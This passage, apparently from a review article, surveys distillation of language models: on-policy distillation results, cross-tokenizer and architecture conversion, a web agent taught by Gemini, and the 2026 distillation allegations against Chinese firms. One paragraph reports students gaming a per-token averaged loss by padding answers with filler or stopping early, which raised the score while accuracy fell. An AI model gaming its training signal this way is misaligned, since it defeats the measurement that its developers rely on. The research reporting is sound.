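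The researchers then made JustRL the student. With its own earlier version as the teacher, JustRL fell back almost exactly to its level before reinforcement learning, which is unsurprising because that teacher was weaker. But training with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, which scores slightly higher than JustRL, lowered its performance to about the same level, along nearly the same path.

Li, Zuo and colleagues infer that the two teachers, both trained on the same R1 traces, give high probability to nearly the same next tokens when they continue a small model's text. The larger teacher is more able, but little of that ability seems to show in its token probabilities on that text. The student therefore learned to write like R1's students, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes that way scores the same as R1's smallest student.

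The researchers propose two conditions for success. The first is that teacher and student reason in compatible ways, which they measured by the overlap between the two models' 16 likeliest tokens at each position. This measure resembles the rank-surprisal ratio but uses text written by the student rather than the teacher. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned more from a 4-billion-parameter base model trained by reinforcement learning than from the ordinary Qwen3-4B, although the two teachers scored about the same. The reinforcement-trained teacher had a higher overlap with the student at the start. The ordinary Qwen3-4B's overlap later caught up, but its student still scored lower.

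Their second condition is that the teacher has something new to offer. After further reinforcement learning, R1's 7-billion-parameter student closed a much larger share of the gap as a teacher than the original version did. The evidence is convincing, but "new knowledge" is a loose term, because the researchers have no separate measure of what a teacher knows that its student doesn't. They identify it mainly by whether teaching works. All their tests are also in mathematics.

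In successful runs, the overlap between the tokens that the student and teacher considered likely rose from about 72% to 91%, while in failed runs it barely changed. The shared tokens held 97% to 99% of both models' probability throughout, and training on those tokens alone gave nearly the full benefit. On-policy distillation evidently works mostly by shifting probability among tokens that both models already consider likely.

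A poor match between teacher and student can sometimes be overcome. In the same study, Qwen3-1.7B-Base did much better with the ordinary Qwen3-4B as its teacher after first copying 200,000 of that teacher's answers. The student also learned more from the same maths problems when the prompt asked for an answer in the format the teacher had seen during its own training.

### Where the teacher's scores mislead

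A student can become more like its teacher without getting better at finding the right answer. For example, a teacher might give a low score to "4" just because it would have written "four". In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such preferences from useful corrections. At selected points in a student's answers, they had the student finish the answer many times after each likely next token, and counted how often each choice led to a correct result. From these counts they calculated the update that would raise the student's chance of success fastest, then compared its direction with that of the teacher's update. The result is 1 if the two directions are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

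| Student and test | Student's answer correct | Student's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, reading comprehension | 0.046 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reading comprehension | 0.010 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MMLU | 0.021 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU | 0.034 | 0.098 |

The teacher's scores were more useful when the student was getting the answer wrong, but even then their usefulness averaged only about 0.1. Most of the change they make at any one token has little to do with getting the answer right, and the method works because the small useful part adds up over many tokens. No single teacher was best in every case. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, larger models were better teachers than the student itself on reading comprehension, but not on MMLU.

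Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, compared whole answers to check whether a teacher gives higher average scores to a student's correct answers than to its wrong ones. Their strongest teacher, a version of Qwen3-4B trained further by reinforcement learning, scored the wrong answers higher, and its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. A 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained the same way also scored wrong answers higher at first but stopped doing so during training, and its student did best of all. The Qwen3-4B teacher's failure seems to conflict with Li, Zuo and colleagues' success in using a reinforcement-trained 4-billion-parameter teacher with the same student. One possible reason for the difference is that Li, Zuo and colleagues' teacher, like the student, came directly from a base model.

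Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable", since a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that students could still exploit it through the length of their answers, because the trainer averaged the scores over all the tokens in an answer. For example, a wrong answer of 500 tokens whose scores add up to −50 has an average of −0.1. Adding 4,500 tokens of filler with scores near zero raises the average to about −0.01, which almost removes the penalty. Some students did ramble until they hit the length limit, while others wrote a safe opening such as "We are given the problem" and stopped. In both cases the average score rose while accuracy fell. Limiting the size of individual scores fixed this.

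They also tested whether students could solve new problems or had only become more reliable on problems they could already solve. Distilled versions of Qwen3-1.7B-Base did better than the base model with up to 64 attempts per problem, but the base model had roughly caught up by 1,024 attempts. This is compatible with the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which says that on-policy distillation also improved results over 64 attempts. A method that only shifts probability among tokens the student was already likely to produce would probably have this limit.

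### Long answers

The T² argument implies that the teacher's corrections should matter most in long answers, but that is also where they are least reliable. Li, Zuo and colleagues took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points, and let the teacher finish. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than when the student continued on its own. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 2 points higher. Answers this long have often gone wrong, so the drop may be less steep in ordinary ones. Still, it means that the teacher can't recover from the student's worst situations, and the better bound requires that it can.

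Students did best when they could write up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable in its later stages. The instability began at the ends of the answers, where the students' choices grew erratic, and spread towards the beginning as training went on.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, tried a simple alternative in which the student writes one answer to each prompt before training begins, the teacher scores those answers once, and the student trains on the fixed set. The answers stay fairly short because the student writes them before training could lengthen them. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems. The student in the last row is a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model learning from its own mathematics specialist.

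| Student and teacher | Overlap at start | Before | Fresh answers, up to 16,000 tokens | Fresh answers, up to 4,000 tokens | Fixed answers | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B from Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 62.5% | 9.0 | 26.2 | 30.7 | 39.8 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 62.5% | 18.3 | 44.9 | 52.5 | 57.4 | 62.1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 from its specialist | 89.3% | 67.1 | 74.1 | 74.8 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

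Fixed answers did better in the first two rows, but more than half of their lead over the longer fresh answers in the second row disappears when fresh answers also stop at 4,000 tokens. Fixed answers did better in 14 of the 17 model pairs tested, with training up to 11.4 times faster. Their advantage tended to be larger when the two models' most likely tokens overlapped less at the start (a correlation of −0.73).

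This shortcut doesn't work for a student whose first answers are too poor. When Zhao and colleagues started from a base model, training on fresh answers worked better than training on fixed ones. They also found that copying the teacher before training on fixed answers lowered the final score, whereas Li, Zuo and colleagues had found that copying helped before ordinary on-policy distillation. The results probably differ because Li, Zuo and colleagues started from a base model, while Zhao and colleagues' students in this test had already learned to write reasonable answers.

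### Does the advantage hold at equal compute?

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) ran the most carefully controlled comparison in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. Every run had 150 updates, and they separately varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the text, the direction of the KL divergence, and the size of the updates. The best result was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's.

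The choice of divergence mattered much more. Forward KL reached 71% to 73% in every combination, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. In further arithmetic tests, reverse KL did better on text that the student was likely to write, while forward KL worked well on any text. The reputation of on-policy training may therefore come partly from comparisons that change both the divergence and who wrote the text. Piskorz and colleagues also found no sign that on-policy training makes a student forget less of its other abilities, because forgetting depended on the size of the updates.

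Comparing the methods after equal numbers of updates also favours on-policy distillation, because each of its updates uses more compute. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) estimates that an on-policy update uses 3.6 times as much compute as an update on teacher-written text with stored teacher probabilities, mostly because the teacher has to be run on new text every time. With equal compute, copying the teacher's text gives higher accuracy on familiar kinds of question in this experiment.

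Training on the student's own text did help with problems harder than those in training. After training on arithmetic puzzles with three numbers, students that had learned from their own text did 10% to 15% better on puzzles with four. It is unknown whether this advantage would remain at equal compute, and it didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning. The main experiments also used short answers, averaging 94 to 135 tokens, so errors had little room to compound. With answers averaging 622 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL did better at the smaller update size. This matches the theory, but it comes from a single run.

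Thinking Machines' saving of 9 to 30 times is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only the last stage of training, which raised the score from 60% to 70%. Adding the 400,000 prompts that both methods started from reduces the saving to between 3.4 and 4.4 times. The score for copying at 2 million prompts is also an extrapolation. The two methods used different teachers as well. The copied answers came from QwQ-32B, while the on-policy teacher was actually Qwen3-8B, an unusually good match because it is the finished version of the student's own base model.

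Zhao and colleagues also compared the student's answers with the teacher's, using nearly equal compute, since in their method the teacher scores fixed text whoever wrote it. In both pairs they tested, the student learned more from its own answers than from the teacher's. But they trained on both kinds of text with reverse KL, which Piskorz and colleagues found works badly on a teacher's writing, so this isn't a fair test of ordinary copying.

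The best-supported gain at equal compute is therefore limited to students that have already copied so much that more copying helps little. A well-matched teacher can then improve the student with less compute by scoring the student's own answers.

### Several teachers, one student

On-policy distillation can also combine several specialist models into one. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single student model on the student's own answers, with the specialists as teachers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists in this way, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a version with seven. For Motif 3, the student answers a prompt and the specialist in that subject scores the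 answer, without a program checking whether it is correct.

Developers disagree about how much of each teacher's distribution to use. Motif 3's developers used only the probability of the token the student wrote. DeepSeek matched probabilities across the full vocabulary because, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), it considers one-token estimates too noisy and unstable. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) found that comparing several likely tokens worked better than comparing one for a document-reading model with 0.8 billion parameters. Li, Zuo and colleagues saw no such difference, but they used a single teacher that was well matched to its student.

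The specialists usually start as copies of one model, so they share a vocabulary and much of their style. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) makes them from the student itself. Sharing a starting model also makes it possible to combine the specialists' weights directly, which takes less compute than distillation. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a study of five specialists that work with images as well as text, merging the weights closed 67% of the gap between the starting model and the teachers before any distillation. The paper also cites work in which weight merging recovered most of the gains, and well-tuned copying matched on-policy distillation from several teachers. A claim that on-policy distillation is responsible for uniting the specialists therefore needs a comparison with both weight merging and copying.

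### A model as its own teacher

A teacher doesn't have to be a different model. It can be the same model with more information. Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, describe the basic version. The student sees only a problem x and writes an answer, while a second copy of the model also sees the correct solution s. The loss at each token is

KL( p(· | x, text so far) ‖ p(· | x, s, text so far) )

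The two copies have the same weights, so all the teacher's advantage comes from the extra information, s. If the student is about to add two numbers it should multiply, the teacher, given the solution, will probably assign "add" a lower probability. In training, the student learns to make the same choice without the solution. The extra information can also be an error message from a program the student wrote, or an instruction to be brief. Cui and colleagues estimate that not having to load a second model saves 40% to 60% of GPU memory.

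The extra information helps only if the student can follow it. Armandpour and colleagues found that replacing the full solution with a summary made the teacher's advice nearly twice as useful for a student with 1.7 billion parameters, but slightly less useful for one with 0.6 billion. Showing a wrong solution next to the correct one helped on hard mathematics but hurt on simple questions.

The student can also learn to be overconfident. A teacher that can see the answer has no uncertainty about it, so its scores discourage the student from expressing doubt. Cui and colleagues cite work in which students trained this way improved on the kind of problem they had practised but got worse on others.

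An earlier version of a model can also be its teacher. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and ordinary chat. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, using only chat prompts, brought the instruction-following score back up to 83% and raised the document score to 41%.

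## Can ability pass between different architectures, or out of a closed model, through text alone?

An earlier version of a model is an easy teacher because it shares the student's vocabulary, architecture and writing style, while a teacher from another family may share none of these. The companies behind the strongest models mostly sell access to replies and don't release the weights, so students of those models have little to learn from except text.

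### When the vocabularies differ

Matching probabilities token by token works only if both models split text in the same places. If the teacher splits "distillation" into "dist" and "illation", while the student splits it into "distill" and "ation", the two models predict from different points partway through the word. Both make a prediction at the start of the word, but the teacher's probability for "dist" covers every word it would begin with that token, including words like "distaste" that the student's probability for "distill" doesn't cover.

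*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti, 2025) gets around this by comparing stretches of text instead of tokens. The method runs both models over the same text and looks for the shortest stretches that begin and end at a token boundary in both vocabularies. In this example the stretch is the whole word. A model's probability for a stretch is the product of its probabilities for the tokens in it:

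P(stretch) = p(token 1 | text before) × p(token 2 | text before, token 1) × …

If the teacher gives its two tokens probabilities of 0.40 and 0.90, the word's probability is their product, 0.36. If the student gives its own two tokens 0.25 and 0.80, the word's probability is 0.20. For each stretch of text, the loss compares the probabilities of that text and of anything else, which here are (0.36, 0.64) for the teacher and (0.20, 0.80) for the student. The KL divergence from teacher to student is about 0.069 nats, and training lowers it by raising the student's 0.20 towards 0.36. The match is approximate because the product covers only one way of splitting the text into tokens. A vocabulary with its own token for "distillations", for instance, divides the probability differently.

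With this method, the student learns the probability the teacher gave the written word, but not how the teacher divided the remaining probability among the alternatives, which is part of what makes a teacher's probabilities valuable. The method still needs the teacher to provide probabilities, so it can't be used with a teacher that returns only text.

Generated text avoids the problem because the student splits it into its own tokens. But it gives a noisier signal, as Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*. Suppose the teacher writes a token it gave a 5% probability, and the student gives that token 40%. Matching the teacher's probabilities would lower the student's towards 5%, but training on the text raises it above 40%. Such errors average out only over many samples.

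Yan and colleagues nevertheless greatly improved a student by training it on text from a very different model. The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B and the student was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has a different architecture, vocabulary and pretraining data. After training on 448,000 samples, the student scored 88.5% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025. Without this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 62.5% and 45.8% in the separate tests described earlier. OpenAI reports a score of 92.5% for the teacher on AIME 2025 at its highest reasoning setting, so the student closed very roughly 80% of the gap on that test.

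The same teacher's traces had made Qwen3-8B worse at programming in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, so the right training can evidently overcome the obstacle of an unfamiliar style. Yan and colleagues first trained their student on samples drawn at a low temperature, which are more uniform and easier to learn, and then on more varied ones. In a test with 50,000 mathematics samples, the varied samples left the training loss higher but raised the AIME 2025 score by 4.2 points more than the uniform ones did. Yan and colleagues also favoured answers in which the teacher was confident and the student was not. At the end, they had the teacher finish some answers that the student had begun, which partly remedies exposure bias.

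The student in this experiment trained only on text, but the answers in that text were chosen by the teacher's confidence, which requires the teacher's probabilities. Someone with only a closed model's replies could not have chosen them the same way.

### Replacing attention with a fixed memory

A loss on outputs doesn't depend on the internals of either model, so researchers have used distillation to change a model's architecture. A transformer's attention layers compare each new token with every earlier one, so memory use grows with the length of the text. State-space models and linear-attention models instead keep a fixed-size state that they update with each new token. They need less compute and memory on long texts, but pretraining one from scratch takes a lot of compute, which is a reason to convert an existing transformer instead.

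In *Transformers to SSMs* (2024), Bick, Li and colleagues converted Phi-1.5, a Microsoft transformer of 1.3 billion parameters, into a version of the state-space model Mamba. They copied the weights outside the attention layers and trained the replacement layers in three stages:

1. Each new layer learned to mix information from earlier tokens in the same proportions as the attention layer it replaced.
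2. Each block learned to produce the teacher's output when given the teacher's input.
3. The whole student learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

The stages used 80 million, 160 million and 2.76 billion tokens, or 3 billion in total, while training the teacher took 150 billion. The student averaged 62.6% on six standard tests of language and common sense, compared with 64.9% for the teacher.

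*RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) later needed even less text. It converted Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters to linear attention with 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of what the teachers had trained on. So few tokens are enough because the student starts with most of the teacher's weights. The results are therefore good evidence that attention layers can be replaced with little training, but they give little support to the idea that a model's knowledge can pass through its outputs in so few tokens. This method can't convert a closed model because it needs the weights and internal activations.

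What converted models lose most noticeably is exact recall of earlier text. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit by counting. A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values. To repeat any text of L tokens from a vocabulary of V, a model needs a different state for each of the V^L possible texts, so

b ≥ L log₂ V

This limit would allow a state of one million 16-bit numbers, or 16 million bits, to hold about a million random tokens at 15 bits each. Trained models fall far short of it. When Jelassi and colleagues tested pretrained models on looking up numbers in a phone book given in the prompt, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion once the book was long enough.

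The weakness seems to lie in a small part of the network. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) found that transformers retrieve information through a few attention heads, the units that select which earlier tokens to read. Some heads gather the relevant pieces of text and others combine them. Disabling just one of these heads in a pruned Llama 3.1 8B reduced its MMLU score from 66% to 25%, the level expected from guessing, because the model could no longer pick out the letter of the right answer. State-space models develop similar heads, but theirs spread attention smoothly where retrieval needs a sharp choice. After conversion, a student may therefore score low on MMLU because it can't find the answer in the question, even though it still has the knowledge.

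The usual remedy is to keep some of the teacher's attention layers. *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), by Junxiong Wang, Daniele Paliotta and colleagues, describes hybrids built this way that were almost perfect at finding one planted sentence in texts 20 times longer than those used for distillation. But finding one conspicuous sentence is an easy kind of recall, and a model that does it well may still struggle to look up entries in a long phone book.

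### Pretraining on text that a model has rewritten

Model-written text can also be used in pretraining. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues had an instruction-tuned model rewrite noisy web pages in cleaner styles, such as encyclopedia prose or questions and answers. Pretraining on a mixture of original and rewritten pages was about three times faster than on the original pages alone.

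The most thorough comparison of model-written text with ordinary web text is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 1,000 training runs. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. When the data budget was large, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Training only on textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch led to clearly higher loss on many kinds of real text, especially in small runs.

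*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports that models train up to 7.7 times faster on its rewritten text than on open web data. It also reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on this text outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model trained for as long on Cosmopedia, an older collection of model-written text. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it is reassuring that Kang and colleagues independently found a similar speed-up. Neither figure includes the computation needed to rewrite the text.

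Much of this gain may not count as distillation. Kang and colleagues found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better training text. If the student were absorbing the generator's ability, a stronger generator should help. The simpler explanation is that most of the content comes from the original web pages, and the generator puts it in a form that is easier to learn from.

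### A web agent taught by a closed model

In other experiments the ability clearly comes from the teacher. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) used only text from Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model, to teach a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to operate websites. Gemini explored copies of six sites, including a forum, a shop and a map, and made up 3,000 tasks. It then attempted each task from a fresh start and judged whether it had succeeded. Lù and Reddy fine-tuned Qwen on 16,353 examples from the 2,322 attempts Gemini judged successful, each example pairing a page with Gemini's reasoning and next action.

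The main test, WebArena, uses the same six sites but has tasks written by people. The other four tests use unfamiliar sites or pages.

| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 31.0 | 41.5 | 51.2 | 52% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks that depend on images) | 28.5 | 33.9 | 49.0 | 26% |
| WorkArena L1 (basic tasks in business software) | 33.3 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 39% |
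| WorkArena++ L2 (longer tasks in the same software) | 2.2 | 9.7 | 41.6 | 19% |
| MiniWoB (single skills, such as filling in a form) | 63.2 | 69.0 | 74.7 | 50% |

The student improved on all five tests, so it had done more than memorise how to navigate six sites. On WebArena it matched the undistilled Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size. It recovered least on the long business tasks, where one wrong click can spoil many later steps.

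Lù and Reddy also changed the reasoning in the training data and kept everything else the same. The teacher's reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters per step.

| Reasoning in the training data | Student's score on WebArena |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5 |
| None, actions only | 33.6 |
| Cut off after 500 characters | 31.0 |
| Cut off after 250 characters | 26.8 |
| No training | 31.0 |

The reasoning accounts for most of the gain. Students can learn without the teacher's original traces, but in this case they improved by only 2.6 points, or about ten of the 381 tasks. Lù and Reddy suggest that cut-off reasoning was worse than none because it taught the student to stop in mid-thought. Only one student was trained for each version, so the ten-task difference between no reasoning and reasoning cut off after 500 characters could be luck. The drop of 30 tasks when the reasoning was removed is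 less likely to be luck, as is the further drop of 26 with the shortest fragments.

A closed model may also show less of its reasoning than it uses. When Lù and Reddy used Gemini's default thinking budget instead of a smaller one, the reasoning in its replies didn't get longer, and the student trained on those replies scored only 24.4%, a drop of 17 points. They suspect that more of the reasoning was hidden and that the replies contained something closer to a summary. Gemini itself also did worse with the default budget, by 3 to 12 points depending on the site, but that seems too little to explain the student's drop.

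The choice of closed teacher also mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro on WebArena, at 53.8% to 51.2%, but it succeeded less often on the invented tasks for most of the sites. An older 8-billion-parameter student scored 27.0% after learning from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.2% after learning from Gemini 3 Pro.

### The 2023 finding that imitators copied style

By 2023, developers had begun fine-tuning small open models on conversations with ChatGPT, and the resulting models seemed almost as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach more strictly, training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised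 way of answering, and raters who didn't check the facts couldn't tell the difference. On standard tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, however, more imitation data brought little or no improvement.

Another of the paper's experiments has held up better than the claim in its title. It showed that imitation could already pass on a narrow ability in 2023, if the training text exercised that ability. On Natural Questions, a test of factual questions, a 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20% and ChatGPT scored 31%. Training the base model on a broad mixture of conversations lowered its score to 15%. Training it on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test raised its score to 27%, closing 64% of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating everything a closed model can do would take an enormous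 amount of data, and that open developers would do better to improve their base models.

Base models have since improved, and they now have much more knowledge for a teacher's examples to organise. The training text has changed too. A chat reply mostly shows a conclusion, while a reasoning trace or a record of an agent's steps shows how to reach one, and developers can discard failed attempts. R1's students and Lù and Reddy's web agent improved on tests with checkable results, where a confident tone doesn't raise the score. The 2023 warning still applies to claims based on how good a student's replies sound, and to abilities that the training text doesn't exercise.

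*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, describes the benefits as similarly uneven. A developer without a full training pipeline for some ability can gain a lot quickly by distilling a leading model in that area. But the essay argues that most distillation is more mundane, and uses many tokens to refine existing data into a small amount of good training text.

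### The allegations of 2026

Distillation of closed models became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese companies of using Claude to train their own models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that accounts linked to Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

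Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger numbers. Its counts cover different periods for different companies, so the last column here shows daily averages.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
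| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's count overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding the two would double-count the overlap. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime and MiniMax but gives no totals for them.

On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made their own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely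 a supplement".

Some dates in the agencies' account are inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek used GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. All three came out after the original R1 was released in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. They could have contributed to DeepSeek's later updates, but not to the original R1, whose students the earlier sections describe. During the review of its *Nature* paper in 2025, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though it accepted that the web text used for pretraining would have included some AI-generated material.

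Most of the public replies to the 2026 allegations came from the Chinese government. China's commerce ministry called them groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models. The foreign ministry spoke of unfounded accusations and smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

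DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered a Chinese newspaper's request for comment by 25 June.

In July, US officials claimed that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Outside researchers objected that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The agencies repeated the claim in their September advisory and named Claude Fable 5 as a source, but they don't say how much the distilled data improved Kimi K3.

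### Exchanges are not a measure of ability

None of these disclosures measures how much any company's models gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that they also don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. NSA, CISA and FBI infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the activity, which is evidence of effort rather than results. Anthropic comes closest to addressing the question, saying that its own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the companies collected, and that the gains can extend to dangerous subjects while Claude's safeguards do not carry over. But it doesn't give scores, identify the student model or say how much data it used.

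The number of exchanges can't replace that measurement, partly because not every exchange is a training example. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges during one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected. DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its replies, and Moonshot saved at least some of these for training, according to the report. Several companies also used Claude to grade other models' answers or to help write software. These uses may have been valuable, but to different degrees, which a single total doesn't show.

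The research described so far also shows no fixed relationship between the amount of data and the ability gained. In 2023, 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversation did little to raise a student's test scores, while Lù and Reddy raised their student's scores by 10.5 points with 16,353 well-chosen examples. To find out how much Claude's text helped Qwen or Kimi, someone would have to train the same model with and without it, and only the accused companies have the models and data to do that.

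Claims about countermeasures are similarly uncertain. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic said in an October update that, in early results, its new safeguards cut the data distillers can collect by 90% to 99%. In Lù and Reddy's experiment, a student trained on 12% of the successful attempts gained one point instead of 10.5, so a cut of 90% or more might remove nearly all the benefit. But a company collecting 151 million exchanges, the scale alleged of Alibaba, would still have about 1.5 million after a 99% cut, nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to train all six of R1's students.

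## What does a student lose that its test scores do not show?

A student can score almost as well as its teacher and still give different answers, be too confident in its wrong answers, or comply with requests the teacher would refuse. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether students make the same predictions as their teachers, mainly in image classifiers. The student often had the same architecture as the teacher, so it had the capacity to copy the teacher perfectly.

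On an easy task, the student almost always gave the same answer as its teacher. The teacher was a small network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits from 200 images. A student of the same design, trained on the teacher's probabilities for a much larger set of images, agreed with it on more than 99% of test images. But with a larger network and CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even when the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the training set.

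If a student and its teacher are both good classifiers, they will agree on many images simply because both are right, so some of their agreement isn't copying. As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained other students on a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

Closer copying also didn't always make the student more accurate. When the teacher was a single network with the same architecture as the student, the student started out more accurate than the teacher but lost that lead as more synthetic images increased their agreement. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks that was more accurate than the student, the student's accuracy rose slightly as agreement increased. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studied students with the same architecture as their teachers across different amounts of data and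 found a strong correlation between agreement and the gain from distillation, although agreement never reached 100%.

### Why an identical network fails to copy its teacher

One possible cause is that the student was trained on too few of the teacher's answers to match it on other inputs. Stanton and colleagues tried many ways of varying the training images, with an ensemble of five networks as the teacher. Simple flips and crops gave 84.5% agreement between student and teacher, and the best alternative, which blends pairs of images, gave 86%. They also trained teachers on half of the CIFAR-100 images. Students distilled on the other half matched the teacher more closely than students distilled on the teacher's own half, but were less accurate. Using both halves brought agreement to only about 85%, so the choice of data explains little of the shortfall.

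The larger problem was that students didn't match their teachers even on the images used for distillation. Agreement on those images was 95% when they included 50,000 synthetic images, and 60% when training combined several strong alterations of the images. In a simpler experiment with a smaller network, agreement on the training images was 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The student could have matched the teacher perfectly by ending up with the same weights, but training didn't find that solution.

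Stanton and colleagues then measured how much of a head start the student needed. They set its initial weights to

λ × (teacher's final weights) + (1 − λ) × (random weights)

The student settled on a poor solution when λ was 0.25 or below, but reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher at 0.375. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights didn't help. It agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% when it started from unrelated random weights.

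This is good evidence that optimisation is the main obstacle for these networks. The researchers also saw low fidelity in a text classifier, but the exact figures probably don't apply to today's language models, because their students usually start from pretrained rather than random weights.

### Losses outside the main score

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should treat distillation as a lossy projection. Training and testing compare the student with the teacher on a few observable properties and leave everything else free to change. Papers typically show that the student's test score is close to the teacher's, and readers tend to infer that other properties, such as knowing when not to answer, are close too. That doesn't follow if neither the training nor the test exercised those properties.

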